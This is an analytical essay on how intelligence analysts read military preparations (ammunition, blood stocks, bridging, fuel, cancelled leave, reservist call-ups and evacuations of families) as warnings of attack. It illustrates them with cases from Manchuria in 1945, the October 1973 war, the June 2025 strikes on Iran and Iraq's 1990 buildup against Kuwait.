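A government that mobilizes to coerce an opponent also needs the opponent to notice. India gained nothing from the mobilization unless Islamabad and Washington knew about it, whereas a government planning a surprise attack would prefer to hide its preparations. A costly step taken in secret is therefore better evidence of an attack than the same step taken openly. But open preparations don't rule out an attack. Grabo writes that Moscow made no great effort to hide its deployments around Czechoslovakia before it invaded in 1968.

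### Frightened defenders

Pakistan mobilized too, moving troops to the Indian border and laying mines there. An analyst who looked only at the Pakistani army would have seen many of the steps that India was taking. An expensive preparation can be worthwhile for a state that fears invasion as well as for one that plans to invade, so the last premise of the argument fails unless analysts can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

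Grabo's guideline is that ground forces beyond the reasonable needs of defence are probably offensive, and the inference is stronger when large-scale mobilization and heavy supply movements accompany them. But it is hard to judge what defence reasonably requires. In Slantchev's model, the same forces raise a state's chance of winning whether it attacks or is attacked, so an observer cannot infer their purpose from their size alone. A nervous general staff may also overestimate its opponent and mobilize far more than an outside analyst thinks necessary. Grabo's guideline works best when the imbalance is extreme. In 1968 the Soviet force around Czechoslovakia was large enough to meet Soviet doctrine for an offensive against resistance, and Moscow plainly did not need it to hold off the Czechoslovak army.

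Grabo also treats a sudden rush to protect the population as a sign that the state expects retaliation soon. China showed no great concern with civil defence in the summer of 1950, then greatly accelerated its measures shortly before it intervened in Korea. She gives similar weight to stockpiles of rails, ties and road-building machinery placed along supply routes for quick repairs, unless an opponent is clearly getting ready to strike first. That exception is important in China's case, because American and allied troops were advancing towards its border in the autumn of 1950. Beijing therefore had reason to prepare for bombing even if it had decided to stay out of the war.

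Urgency does not reliably distinguish attackers from defenders. Grabo contrasts the Soviet Union's leisurely buildup along the Chinese border, which took years, with its rush before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But a state that expects to be invaded next week will also hurry, and a patient attacker may not. North Korea showed few signs of haste before its attack in June 1950, though American intelligence collection there was so poor that analysts might have missed them.

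A frightened defender may also decide to strike first. In May 1967, Egypt closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping, and both countries mobilized. Israel relied heavily on reservists whom its economy could not spare for long, so its readiness was perishable and waiting was expensive. Before 1 June, according to Grabo, American intelligence had concluded that Israel was ready to launch a successful pre-emptive attack with little or no warning, and that Egypt showed no sign of planning to move first. Israel attacked on 5 June. The analysts had got it right by asking which side could gain from striking soon, which they could answer without deciding whether Israel had first mobilized to defend itself.

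## Supplies and equipment: ammunition, blood, bridges and fuel

Any side that plans to strike first will need far more ammunition, fuel and surgeons than it uses in training. Grabo thinks the level of supply activity can be the most important sign of whether a war is coming. She describes a warning specialist who, if able to place a spy anywhere in an enemy's armed forces, would choose the office of the chief of rear services (the Soviet bloc's term for supply and support).

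Her rule is that the supply buildup "always will be greater for combat than for exercises". This is a safe assumption when comparing combat and exercises by the same force. But a very large exercise can use more fuel than a small war, so analysts can learn little from the total tonnage unless they know how much that force would use in an exercise.

### Ammunition

An exercise can use very little ammunition, because troops fire blanks and staffs order simulated barrages. For live firing on ranges, armies ration a yearly training allotment because shells are expensive and wear out gun barrels. A unit going into combat takes its basic load of ammunition and needs much more in depots behind it.

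Soviet planners counted ammunition in "units of fire", a fixed number of rounds for each type of weapon. The unit for a 122 mm howitzer was 80 rounds, or 1,440 for a battalion of 18 howitzers. Those shells weigh about 31 tons without propellant or crates, and a major offensive called for several units of fire. The same battalion would use 180 rounds if it fired ten per gun on a training range.

Ammunition depots are fairly easy to find, because safety rules make armies spread the bunkers out, bank them with earth and keep them away from barracks. Observers can watch for queues of trucks at the gates or crates stacked in the open near gun positions. Grabo thinks that an emptying depot near the front probably means troops are receiving their combat ammunition. In 1968, for example, even the watchtower guards left a Soviet division's emptied dump in East Germany. She thinks that a depot emptying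 far to the rear more likely means equipment is going to reserve or under-strength units. Several depots emptying together are better evidence than one, because a single depot might only be closing for repairs.

Stocks can move forward long before an attack. The Soviet Union began shipping ammunition to the Far East for its 1945 offensive soon after the Tehran conference of late 1943, more than a year and a half ahead. Some people who noticed complained that the supplies were being wasted while the German front needed them. Troops usually receive their ammunition much later, often in the last days before an attack, because loaded vehicles are dangerous to park in rows and soldiers lose some of what they are issued.

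Some armies, however, keep their vehicles loaded with ammunition in peacetime. During the Cold War, American armoured units in West Germany kept much of their combat ammunition on their tanks or close by, since they expected little notice of a Soviet attack. An observer who watched for those units to draw ammunition might have had no warning before they fought. In armies that store ammunition separately, the main innocent explanations for issuing it are a live-fire exercise, the replacement of ageing stock and a precautionary alert. If observers can estimate the quantity, they can usually tell whether a live-fire exercise explains it. The quantity is much less help in distinguishing preparations for attack from an alert, or from a government's attempt to make a threat believable by arming its troops.

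### Blood and medical support

Grabo suggests that medical support may differ more between war and peace than any other kind of supply. In an exercise, field hospital staff put up tents and practise on volunteers with painted wounds. The hospital needs real medicines only for accidents and ordinary illness. In a war it needs surgeons, anaesthetics, antibiotics, ambulances and blood.

"Blood supplies" is too vague to be a good indicator because blood products have very different shelf lives. American blood banks generally follow the storage limits below, and other countries' limits are similar. The freeze-dried products come mainly from France and Germany.

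| Product | Storage | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets, which help blood to clot | Room temperature, with constant agitation | 5 to 7 days |
| Platelets, cold-stored for bleeding patients | Refrigerator | 14 days |
| Whole blood | Refrigerator | 21 or 35 days, depending on the preservative |
| Red cells | Refrigerator | 42 days |
| Plasma, the liquid part of blood | Freezer at −18°C or colder | 1 year; up to 5 days once thawed |
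| Red cells, frozen with glycerol | Freezer at −65°C or colder | 10 years; 1 to 14 days once thawed |
| Freeze-dried plasma | Room temperature | About 15 months to 2 years |

A delivery of room-temperature platelets to a field hospital suggests that somebody expects casualties within days. A delivery of red cells suggests that they expect casualties within several weeks. Frozen plasma provides little evidence about timing, since an army can buy it a year ahead.

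An army that keeps refrigerated blood ready must constantly replace it. If it wants 5,000 units of red cells on hand near the border, about 120 will expire every day, even if nobody is wounded. The real figure is higher, because blood is already several days old after testing and delivery. But the army can send ageing units to civilian hospitals, which would have needed blood anyway, so a long bluff is easier to sustain than the expiry rate alone would imply.

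The main weakness of blood as an indicator is that satellites can't distinguish a refrigerated container of blood from one of meat. Analysts depend on informants, intercepted orders or side effects among civilians. The side effects Grabo lists include shortages of drugs and hospital supplies, sudden call-ups of doctors and a big increase in blood collection. An army may also have to buy drugs abroad, as North Vietnam did, with Chinese help, in the early stages of American involvement there. Such purchases can come months before an attack, and they occasionally suggest where the army plans to fight. Large purchases of malaria medicine, for example, make a cold destination unlikely.

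Calling up doctors is harder to hide than stockpiling blood. In many countries, civilian hospitals employ most of the surgeons an army would want in wartime, so calling them up means cancelling operations, and patients notice. A medical exercise might take a few dozen of them for a week, but it has little reason to take hundreds of surgeons and anaesthetists without setting a date for their return.

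Blood drives also have ordinary causes, such as a natural disaster or a seasonal shortage of donors. An army may rehearse refrigerated deliveries with real blood, but it has no reason to use thousands of units. Grabo writes that some medical measures "would appear to be unique to hostilities". Such measures could plausibly distinguish a planned attack from a drill, but are much less likely to distinguish it from a threat or a defence against invasion. She reports that some warning analysts thought their profession had paid too little attention to medical preparations, which may be why she gives no peacetime figures for comparison.

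### Bridges and repair stocks

Armies carry floating bridges on trucks, in folded sections that open in the water. One full set of the Soviet PMP bridge, which entered service in the 1960s, makes about 227 metres of roadway strong enough for tanks. Engineers can practise all summer with one set on the same river, but an attacker needs enough sets to cross at several places at once and spare sections to replace those the defender destroys. It also has to leave bridges in place for the supply trucks that follow.

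It is therefore useful to compare the bridging in the area with the rivers ahead of the troops. Grabo values this kind of equipment as evidence because it can show how and where an attack would come, as well as whether one is likely. Large amounts of mobile bridging point to a major river crossing, and a gathering of landing craft points to an attack from the water. If transport aircraft stop flying their usual routes and assemble near airborne troops, she expects a parachute assault.

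Bridge trucks are large and distinctive, and they may sit in a vehicle park for weeks before any bridge is laid. A floating bridge on a border river is an easy target, so engineers have reason to wait until the last hours before an attack to lay one there. They may bridge a river farther back much earlier, as Russian forces did in Belarus in February 2022. Engineers also lay bridges in peacetime after floods, and river crossings are among the things they practise most, so a bridge at an established training site is very weak evidence of a coming attack.

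An exercise might include repairing one stretch of track, but it gives no reason to stockpile rails and ties beside every vulnerable bridge, because the bridges won't be bombed during an exercise. Grabo's indicators also include bypass roads and duplicate bridges at bottlenecks, both of which the North Vietnamese were good at building.

Roads are harder to interpret because they take a long time to build and have civilian uses. She suggests asking whether the work is urgent, has a plausible economic purpose, and goes well beyond what the troops already in the area would need. She also looks at how permanent the buildings are. Standard barracks and family facilities suggest that a garrison will stay for years, while troops passing through on their way to attack will sleep in tents or civilians' houses. These tests are sensible but not always conclusive. When she applied them to China's road-building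 in northwest Laos, she could not tell whether Beijing was improving communications in a remote area or preparing to support a war.

### Fuel, trucks and the supply tail

Tanks usually travel to an exercise by rail, drive around a training area for a few days and return to a base with fuel pumps. In an attack they move away from those pumps, so trucks have to bring them fuel. A T-72, the most common Soviet-designed tank of the later Cold War, holds about 1,200 litres, so refilling a thousand of them once takes 1.2 million litres, or 240 loads in 5,000-litre tanker trucks. The trucks and guns that accompany the tanks also need fuel.

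The best fuel indicators are therefore the means of delivering fuel over long distances, such as tanker units, large collapsible tanks and field pipelines. The Soviet army had special troops for laying pipelines, and Russia still has them. A new pipeline that runs towards a border and doesn't end at a training area is hard to explain as part of an exercise. A new fuel depot is weaker evidence. Grabo says that analysts often received reports of new depots in Eastern Europe but could usually conclude only that Soviet forces would be better supplied if war came.

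Repair units are another indicator. In an exercise, the army can send broken-down tanks home by train, but an offensive needs recovery vehicles, mechanics, spare engines and replacement gun barrels close behind the fighting. Any large drill includes some of these, so how many there are is more informative than whether they are present.

Civilians are most likely to notice military preparations through their effects on transport. According to Grabo, no country has enough transport to handle a large increase in military traffic without disrupting normal freight. When China moved troops into Manchuria in the summer and autumn of 1950, before it intervened in Korea, several reports described disruption to ordinary goods traffic. Grabo writes that civilians also tend to run short of meat and fuel. But a rich country, or one with large military reserves near its units, may mobilize a modest force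 without causing civilian shortages. Where shortages are routine, one more doesn't prove that a country is mobilizing, so she looks for several unusual ones at the same time.

Peacetime practice causes further false alarms. The Soviet civilian truck units that would have joined the army in wartime periodically rehearsed doing so. An army can also hide real preparations by spreading out its movements. Grabo cites a Soviet military writer who worried that a sudden surge of trains into Eastern Europe would give warning, and who proposed sending reinforcements gradually while normal freight continued.

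Supplies often finish arriving after the combat units do, partly because they are bulky and partly because troops who arrive early slow the buildup by consuming them. In a hypothetical case, a commander wants 60,000 tons in stock before attacking. Trains bring 3,000 tons a day and the troops already in place use 1,000, so the stock grows by 2,000 tons a day and takes 30 days to build. If more divisions arrive and daily use rises to 2,000 tons, building the same stock takes 60 days.

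Grabo warns against being reassured by a pause after the tanks are in place if supplies are still moving. Such a pause can easily look like hesitation, and it wrongly reassured American analysts in early August 1968. Grabo recommends watching supply traffic for clues to when the attacker will be ready, and her main example of someone doing this well is Japanese.

### Manchuria, 1945

By early 1945 Japan was losing its war against the United States and Britain, but it was still at peace with the Soviet Union. Japan's Kwantung Army held Manchuria, in northeast China, which bordered Soviet territory or Soviet-allied Outer Mongolia on three sides. Stalin had secretly promised his allies to attack Japan within two or three months of Germany's defeat.

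Geography gave Japanese intelligence an unusual advantage, because a large Soviet offensive in the Far East would have to be supplied along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where spies, travellers and border observers could count the trains. *Study of Strategical and Tactical Peculiarities of Far Eastern Russia* (Hayashi, 1955) describes a region that could not feed or arm itself. Hayashi, a former colonel, had run the Japanese army's intelligence section on the Soviet Union for part of the war. The section's successors estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Far East produced about two thirds of its own grain and petroleum and 38 percent of its steel.

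The trains began carrying troops east in late February. At the peak, in May and June, Hayashi gives a daily average of about ten troop trains and five munitions trains. Japanese analysts estimated that 800 to 1,000 troop trains had gone east since Germany's surrender and that each division filled 40 trains, which made 20 to 25 divisions. In late April they had also projected that Soviet strength in the region would reach 1.6 million troops by the end of July. That was very close to the 1.5 million troops for whom the Soviet Union had requested supplies from the United States the previous autumn.

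*Kwantung Army Intelligence Reports on the USSR* (Washington Document Center, 1946) includes translations of two reports from June 1945 in which Japanese analysts assessed signs of a Soviet attack. The trains going east carried steel boats, collapsible boats and bridge girders, which the analysts took as a clue to Soviet plans of attack. They were more careful about the large numbers of trucks arriving, which might only be filling gaps in the divisions' own transport, and they could not tell whether separate supply units were coming too. They also recorded unusually brisk troop movements near the border but put most of them down to manoeuvres. They judged that there was no sign yet of an aggressive plan, though the situation needed watching.

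That judgment may well have been correct in June, seven weeks before the attack. It also shows why the railway was a better indicator than the border. Troops moving near a frontier could be training, but no exercise needed months of priority on the only railway across Siberia.

The Japanese had estimated that the railway would have to concentrate on military traffic for at least 100 days before an attack. The heavy movement began in late April, so the 100 days would end in early August. According to Grabo, Japanese intelligence was reporting by late July that the traffic consisted almost entirely of supplies and rear-service troops. It correctly inferred that the combat units had all arrived, and concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. It received no further warning before 8 August, when the Soviet foreign minister read a declaration of war to Japan's ambassador in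 Moscow. Within hours, Soviet troops crossed into Manchuria, where it was already 9 August.

This reasoning is impressive, but the Japanese army as a whole was less certain than Grabo suggests. In May the Kwantung Army's intelligence section thought the Soviet Union could not attack before 1946, and in late July it still expected no attack before the second half of August. Headquarters in Tokyo came closer, estimating that August and September were the months to watch. The traffic was also more mixed than she describes. Hayashi says troop transport began to fall off "somewhat" from the middle of July, while shipments of aircraft and anti-aircraft guns sped up.

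An observer who expects an attack only after all its supplies have arrived may wait too long, because the Soviet Union attacked before its own were in place. Hayashi reports that many rocket launchers and vehicles were still on the railway when the invasion began, and that a large shipment of horses had only reached Irkutsk. The mechanised force advancing from Outer Mongolia ran short of fuel within three days. He supposes that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August made Moscow hurry, for fear that Japan would surrender first. His American editor was less sure about the haste, and pointed out that Japan had grown so weak by August that a smaller force would do. Either way, the attacker decides how much supply is enough, and that depends on the opponent and on politics as well as on tonnage.

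Supplies were also an uneven guide to where the attack would come. The Kwantung Army could confirm reinforcements only opposite its eastern front, and Hayashi wonders in retrospect whether Moscow meant it to see them. The main attack came from the west, across the near-desert of Outer Mongolia and over a mountain range. The June reports in the Washington Document Center translation are long and mostly concern other places, but they include some signs of this in small entries. These mention road-building in eastern Outer Mongolia with about 50 tractors and more than 200 trucks, and show petrol shipments into Outer Mongolia rising from roughly 330 tons in April to about 1,500 in May.

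The warning also didn't change much in Tokyo. The Soviet Union had announced in April that it would not renew its neutrality pact with Japan, but the pact still had a year to run. According to Hanada, in *The Japanese Army's Intelligence Activities against the Soviet Union as Information Warfare*, many Japanese leaders trusted that it would hold for that year, and the government spent the summer trying to get Moscow to mediate an end to the war. Hanada blames the failure to predict the attack accurately mainly on the difficulty of verifying wartime reports, and quotes Hayashi comparing the work to searching for "extremely small grains of gold dust in mud".

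The train counts were good, so verification can't be the whole explanation. They showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and roughly when it would be able to, but not that Stalin had already decided to. An attack in October would have fitted the same evidence. Tokyo estimated that he would time his entry according to American progress, perhaps waiting until an invasion of Japan had succeeded. Even a government that fully believed the warning could have done little with it, because by Hayashi's figures the 24 Japanese divisions in Manchuria had the fighting power of about eight.

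### Frozen blood, stored tanks and long-range missiles

Armies have since found ways to avoid some of these preparations, or to make them long before a crisis, most clearly with blood. The Dutch armed forces have relied on frozen red cells, platelets and plasma, including in Afghanistan, so that they did not need constant fresh deliveries abroad. The French army has long used freeze-dried plasma, which a medic can mix with water in the field, and in 2018 American regulators authorised it for emergency use by American forces. Some units test soldiers beforehand to find safe donors, then draw fresh whole blood from them when someone is wounded.

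A large war still requires large stocks of blood. Freeze-dried plasma contains no red cells, so it cannot carry oxygen. Frozen red cells need very cold freezers, and technicians must wash out the glycerol before use. The washed cells last two weeks at most. Thawing thousands of units would be a better sign of imminent fighting than an ordinary blood delivery, though it would be harder to observe because it happens indoors. Taking blood from soldiers as needed suits a small raiding force better than an army expecting hundreds of wounded a day, because many of that army's donors will be busy or hurt.

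The main effect is that an absence of blood stocks becomes weaker evidence against an attack. In the invented example used earlier, only one attack in ten went ahead without blood stocks. Suppose newer methods raise that share to half and nothing else changes. Finding blood would still raise the chance of attack from 2 percent to about 21 percent, compared with 32 percent before. But confirming its absence would lower the chance only to about 1 percent, instead of 0.2 percent.

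Equipment stored near the likely battlefield has a similar effect. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, soldiers of an American armoured brigade flew from Georgia to Germany and collected tanks stored there. This avoided the weeks of rail and sea transport that would once have revealed the deployment. Observers can still watch the storage sites, which are few and well known, for the kind of sudden emptying that Grabo describes. However, the United States also takes equipment from these sites for exercises, so its removal is a weaker sign than ship convoys were, and it gives observers less warning.

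Long-range weapons have made large forward depots dangerous. When Ukraine began hitting Russian ammunition dumps with American-supplied guided rockets in the summer of 2022, the Russian army moved its stocks further back and divided them among smaller sites. An attacker that has learned from this may never build the conspicuous stacks of crates that analysts used to look for near a border, but it will still have to move the ammunition. Ukrainian and Western estimates put Russian fire that summer at tens of thousands of shells a day, and 20,000 shells of 152 mm calibre weigh about 870 tons. Smaller and more distant depots require more truck journeys, so some of the evidence will be in road traffic instead of at the depots.

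An attack made only with missiles and aircraft needs no bridges, few surgeons and little extra blood, so the absence of these preparations is some evidence against an invasion but almost none against a bombardment. The preparations for a bombardment are fewer and faster, and some of them look like routine flying. They may still include fuel if the targets are far away. About 30 American tanker aircraft crossed the Atlantic in mid-June 2025, a few days before American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites. The tankers were good evidence that Washington wanted to be able to attack, but sending them would have been just as useful to a president who only wanted Iran to think he might attack.

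## People: cancelled leave, recalled reservists and evacuated families

An attack with missiles and aircraft may need few new supplies, but it still needs crews at their posts, and the other side may retaliate against anyone within range. Warning analysts therefore also check whether an army has stopped letting soldiers go home and whether a government is suddenly sending families home.

### Leave, discharge dates and reservists

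Cancelled leave is the weakest of these indicators. If soldiers get 30 days' leave a year, about 8 percent of them are away on an average day, so cancelling leave adds little to an army's strength. It is also easy to order, and commanders can restore leave the next morning. They seldom need to cancel it for a planned exercise, because they can tell soldiers months in advance which dates to keep free. But a single garrison may cancel leave because of a flood, an inspection or a riot. If a country cancels leave across all its forces and recalls soldiers who have already left, that is much harder to explain as a drill.

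Keeping conscripts past their discharge date does more harm, since it angers them and their parents and keeps them out of civilian jobs. From the late 1960s most Soviet conscripts served two years, and the army replaced about a quarter of them every six months. Each time, it lost its most experienced conscripts and gained recruits who could do very little. A general planning an exercise can schedule it around the changeover, but one who expects to fight within weeks has good reason to keep the departing class. This indicator can appear only around a release date, so its absence in other months is not evidence either way. Armies also delay discharges when they are short of soldiers, as the United States did with tens of thousands during its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

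In October 1962, the day after President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba, the Soviet Union publicly stopped all military leave and postponed discharges from its missile forces, air defences and submarines. This was plainly not a drill, but no Soviet attack followed. Soviet leaders had reason to fear an American attack and wanted Washington to see that their forces were ready.

Reservists held beyond the legal peacetime limit are better evidence of attack preparations, because refresher training rarely lasts more than a few weeks and employers want their workers back. The limit is usually public, so an analyst can work out in advance when the reservists should be home. But a natural disaster or a long standoff could also keep them in uniform, and a government can make a show of releasing some before it attacks, as Egypt did in 1973.

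An analyst can't use this calculation without knowing that a call-up happened and when it began. Grabo writes that American intelligence was often more likely to notice a single submarine moving than a closed society calling up half a million troops. In May 1968 it missed the reservists who filled out the Soviet units on the Czechoslovak border, and it recognised the July mobilization largely because Moscow announced it. North Vietnam openly appealed for recruits in 1964 and 1965, but the analysts who kept the official count of its units would accept only a very small increase without proof of new units. Warning analysts argued that North Vietnam's forces might have doubled, and their colleagues agreed a year later.

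### Heavy training and sudden halts

Heavy training can come months before an attack, while a sudden halt in training is a sign to look for in the last weeks. Months ahead, what troops practise is more informative than how much they practise. In 1941, Japanese pilots rehearsed low torpedo runs over the shallow water of Kagoshima Bay. An observer could have inferred that they might attack ships in a shallow harbour, but not when. The rehearsals also did not show whether Tokyo would give the order, since armed forces rehearse many operations that they never carry out.

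Grabo expects air and naval patrols to increase when a real alert stops routine flying and sailing, because a force that fears imminent fighting needs to watch its borders more than it needs practice. Both changes together are better evidence of a real alert than a drop in routine activity alone, which could be due to a public holiday, bad weather, a fuel shortage or the grounding of an aircraft type after a crash. Comparing activity with the same weeks in earlier years would remove some of these false alarms.

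In the summer of 1968, Moscow announced one exercise after another in and around Czechoslovakia, but Grabo says that the forces involved held no real exercises all summer and that the crisis completely disrupted their normal training programme. An analyst who believed the announcements would have mistaken a near halt in training for a busy season.

Even a correctly identified alert doesn't show that an attack is coming. On 25 October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert after Moscow threatened to act alone in the Middle East, but neither superpower attacked the other. Rezk (2017) writes in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’* that the alert was arguably a dangerous overreaction.

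### Soviet families leave Egypt and Syria, October 1973

That alert came near the end of a war that had begun at 2 p.m. on 6 October, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. The Soviet Union armed both countries and had advisers there, many with their families. According to Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, Moscow did not learn of Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's decision to go to war until October. Victor Israelyan, then a senior Soviet diplomat, later recalled that once Moscow learned the date, it ordered the families to leave, and that the foreign minister accepted the risk that this would reveal the attack.

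The airlift began on the night of 4 October, about a day and a half before the attack. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes how reports of it reached Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, during emergency meetings on the morning of 5 October. Soviet ships were also leaving the Egyptian ports of Alexandria and Port Said. General Staff minutes published by Israel National News show that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria. He thought the Arabs were afraid of an Israeli attack, and did not expect war. The chief of staff, David Elazar, agreed that war was unlikely but put the regular army on high alert and cancelled leave.

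American analysts also saw signs of an evacuation. According to a CIA document quoted by Ynetnews, six Soviet military aircraft flew to Damascus on 5 October, and a jet normally used for important officials made two round trips to Cairo. The CIA concluded that most of the flights were probably evacuating families. On the morning of the attack, American officials believed that as many as 1,000 dependents had left Egypt. Yet in that day's intelligence briefing for President Nixon, analysts still judged that neither side seemed intent on starting a war.

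Analysts considered three explanations for the flights:

- Moscow knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack.
- Moscow feared that Israel was about to attack.
- Egypt and Syria had quarrelled with Moscow and were expelling its people.

An American memorandum written on 6 October, which the State Department has since published, set out the first and third explanations. Rezk reports that the intelligence services preferred the third. They had reason to, because Sadat had expelled about 15,000 Soviet advisers in July 1972 and Saudi Arabia was pressing both countries to break with Moscow. There was also a precedent for the second explanation, since Israel had struck first in 1967.

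The flights did not show which of the first two explanations was right, since families would leave in the same way whichever side was going to attack. But the Israeli government knew that it had no plan to attack, so it could accept the second only by assuming that Moscow was badly mistaken. The mix of passengers could help test the third explanation, expulsion. An expelled military mission would take its advisers home, whereas a patron that feared for its people might evacuate the families and leave the advisers at work. Soon after the war began, the CIA (1973) reported that the evacuees were mainly dependents, which fits fear of war better than expulsion. On the morning of 6 October, however, the evidence was less clear, because some advisers also seemed to be leaving Syria.

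According to Gross (2020) in *Declassified*, Israeli military intelligence had already received a warning at 4:45 p.m. on 5 October. Its sources said that Syria was expelling the Soviet experts, and that the Syrians had explained that they and Egypt intended to go to war with Israel. The message was right about the war, though it may have been wrong about who ordered the departure if Israelyan's account is right. Zeira's service did not pass the warning to the government until 6:35 the next morning. Zeira later said that he did not remember delaying it, and suggested that it might not have seemed to add anything to what his analysts already thought.

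By then, a warning from a different source had changed minds in Israel. At 3:50 a.m. Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that an Egyptian informant had told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that she and her advisers met at 8:05, less than six hours before the attack, to decide how many reservists to call up. Shalom's *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* (2023) reports that later that morning she told the American ambassador that Israel had at first attributed the Soviet departures to fear of an Israeli attack or to a rift.

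In London, the same departures led two officials to opposite conclusions. Colonel John Davies, who ran the Middle East desk of the British assessments staff, told Rezk that the departures confirmed his belief that war was coming. He had already noticed Egyptian stockpiles along the Suez Canal and heavy signals traffic between Egyptians and Soviets. James Craig, a Foreign Office department head, remembered discussing the evacuation thoroughly, failing to understand it, and deciding that Sadat would not attack. Davies sent a warning on Friday afternoon, but a duty clerk decided that it could wait until Monday. Both men were recalling these events decades later, and Davies's account makes him look good. Still, their accounts suggest that the evacuation mostly persuaded people who already had other reasons to expect war.

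The meaning of the evacuation seemed obvious once the shooting started. Henry Kissinger told Nixon that day that the Soviets had apparently removed the families because they expected a conflict (*Arab-Israeli Fighting*, 1973). He later complained to the Soviet ambassador that the evacuation proved Moscow had known war was coming and kept quiet.

### American departures, June 2025

On 11 June 2025 the United States ordered nonessential staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad. It authorised nonessential staff and families to leave Bahrain and Kuwait, and said that military families anywhere in the region could leave too. An ordered departure is compulsory, while an authorised one lets people choose to leave at the government's expense. Rasheed, Azhari and Psaledakis (2025) reported that the military offer mostly concerned Bahrain, where most of the families lived, and that nothing had changed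 at the American embassy or the large American air base in Qatar. The oil price rose by about three dollars a barrel on the news.

Washington was then negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, and the next round of talks was due that Sunday. *U.S. Evacuates Embassy Staff From Middle East Amid Israel-Iran Tensions* (Lee, 2025) reports differing accounts of the evacuation. President Trump said the region could become dangerous, while an Iraqi official said Iraq had seen no threat that required anyone to leave. CBS reported that American officials had learned Israel was fully ready to strike Iran, and that Iran might respond by hitting American sites in Iraq. Daniel Shapiro, a former American ambassador to Israel, thought an attack was possible but not necessarily imminent, because moving staff takes time. He also said the departures could be useful leverage in the talks.

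Israel attacked Iran early on Friday 13 June, less than two days after the United States ordered personnel to leave parts of the Middle East. The departures were evidence of a coming attack, but not that the United States would strike first. American bombers joined in nine days later. Semafor's *US orders evacuations for personnel across the Middle East* (2025) says that officials feared reprisals if Israel went ahead.

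In both 1973 and 2025, the government that moved its people was responding to someone else's plan. Such an evacuation is best treated as a report from a well-placed informant, who may know the date of an attack or may only be nervous. It may also give better warning than the attacker's own behaviour, because a government that plans a surprise has reason to leave its own families where they are, while its allies may put their people's safety ahead of its secrecy. Israel did not empty its cities before 13 June, since that would have alerted Iran.

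### Evacuations that no attack followed

In both of these cases, an attack followed the evacuation within two days, which makes evacuations look like very good indicators. A fair test also has to include evacuations that were not followed by an attack.

| Date | Who left | Apparent reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | American families, from the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba | Kennedy was about to announce the blockade | A settlement; the United States did not invade |
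| February 1967 | Soviet families, from Peking | Hostile crowds besieged the embassy | No war, though border clashes came two years later |
| July 1972 | Soviet advisers, from Egypt | Sadat expelled them | No war for almost 15 months |
| May 2002 | American embassy staff and families, from India | Fear of war between India and Pakistan | No war |
| May 2019 | American staff, from Iraq | Tension with Iran | Trump approved a strike on Iran in June, then called it off |

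The 2019 case is the closest match to 2025, because in both years Washington ordered nonessential staff to leave the same embassy and faced the same adversary. War did not follow within days of the 2019 order. In 2002, during Operation Parakram, the fear of war was reasonable, but some observers thought that the departures, which seemed to predict an Indian attack, helped make one less likely by alarming foreign businesses.

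This list can't supply a base rate, since it contains only well-known cases chosen because no attack quickly followed. An example with invented numbers shows why the base rate matters. Suppose analysts in a crisis put the chance of an attack within a week at 10 percent, and think a well-informed government would evacuate families before 60 percent of such attacks. If it also evacuates families in 10 percent of crises that stay peaceful, an evacuation raises the estimated chance of attack to 40 percent. If it does so in 30 percent, the estimate rises only to 18 percent.

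Someone could replace the second guess with a count for American embassies, because the State Department announces ordered and authorised departures. Many of these departures have nothing to do with an attack by another state. In March 2020, for example, the department let staff at high risk from Covid-19 leave any post in the world.

A government can also evacuate families to frighten an opponent. In late 2017, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, Trump wanted to announce that American military families would leave South Korea, and the White House received word that North Korea would treat this as a sign of imminent attack. He did not make the announcement. Evacuating thousands of families is expensive and disruptive, but it costs far less than mobilizing an army, and a government that only wants concessions can bring the families back afterwards.

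## Coercion or invasion: Iraq on the Kuwaiti border, July 1990

In July 1990 Iraq sent its best troops to the Kuwaiti border while demanding money from Kuwait's government. Few American analysts thought this was an exercise. They disagreed about whether President Saddam Hussein meant to frighten Kuwait or invade it. He may not have decided until the last days of the month.

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt. It accused Kuwait of exceeding its oil quota, which kept prices low, and of stealing oil from the Rumaila field on their shared border. Woods (2008), in *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, draws on Iraqi records that American forces later captured. He lists Iraq's reported demands in mid-July: $2.4 billion for the Rumaila oil, $12 billion for the low prices, cancellation of a $10 billion war debt, and a long lease on the island of Bubiyan. Kuwait was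 rich enough to pay, which is one reason many officials took the troops for a bargaining tool.

### From 17 July to 2 August

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, later published a chronology of what it had seen and concluded, on which the table is based. CENTCOM is the American military command for the Middle East. Both organisations used an alert scale on which level I is the highest.

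| Date | What Iraq did | What American intelligence concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Saddam threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in a speech; unconfirmed reports of troops in southern Iraq | No assessment recorded |
| 19 July | Two divisions moved towards the border | The DIA's senior Middle East officer wrote that this was "not a rehearsal" |
| 20–21 July | Parts of two more armoured divisions arrived, without supply units | A DIA digest called significant force unlikely; alert raised to level III |
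| 22 July | 305 tanks, 167 armoured personnel carriers and 198 artillery pieces stood north of the border | The DIA set up a working group |
| 23 July | More artillery arrived, and work began on a supply site | No assessment recorded |
| 24–25 July | Forces stayed in place | Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but was unlikely to use force; alert raised to level II |
| 27 July | The Republican Guard's supply units moved south | A DIA digest reported that tensions were subsiding |
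| 30 July | Forces stayed in place | Some military action was likely if Kuwait was "resolute" |
| 1 August | Artillery moved to forward assembly areas | Invasion imminent; alert raised to level I |

Estimates of troop numbers vary. Al-Monitor (2015) puts the total above 100,000 by 25 July, and Kuwaiti officers gave a similar figure three days later.

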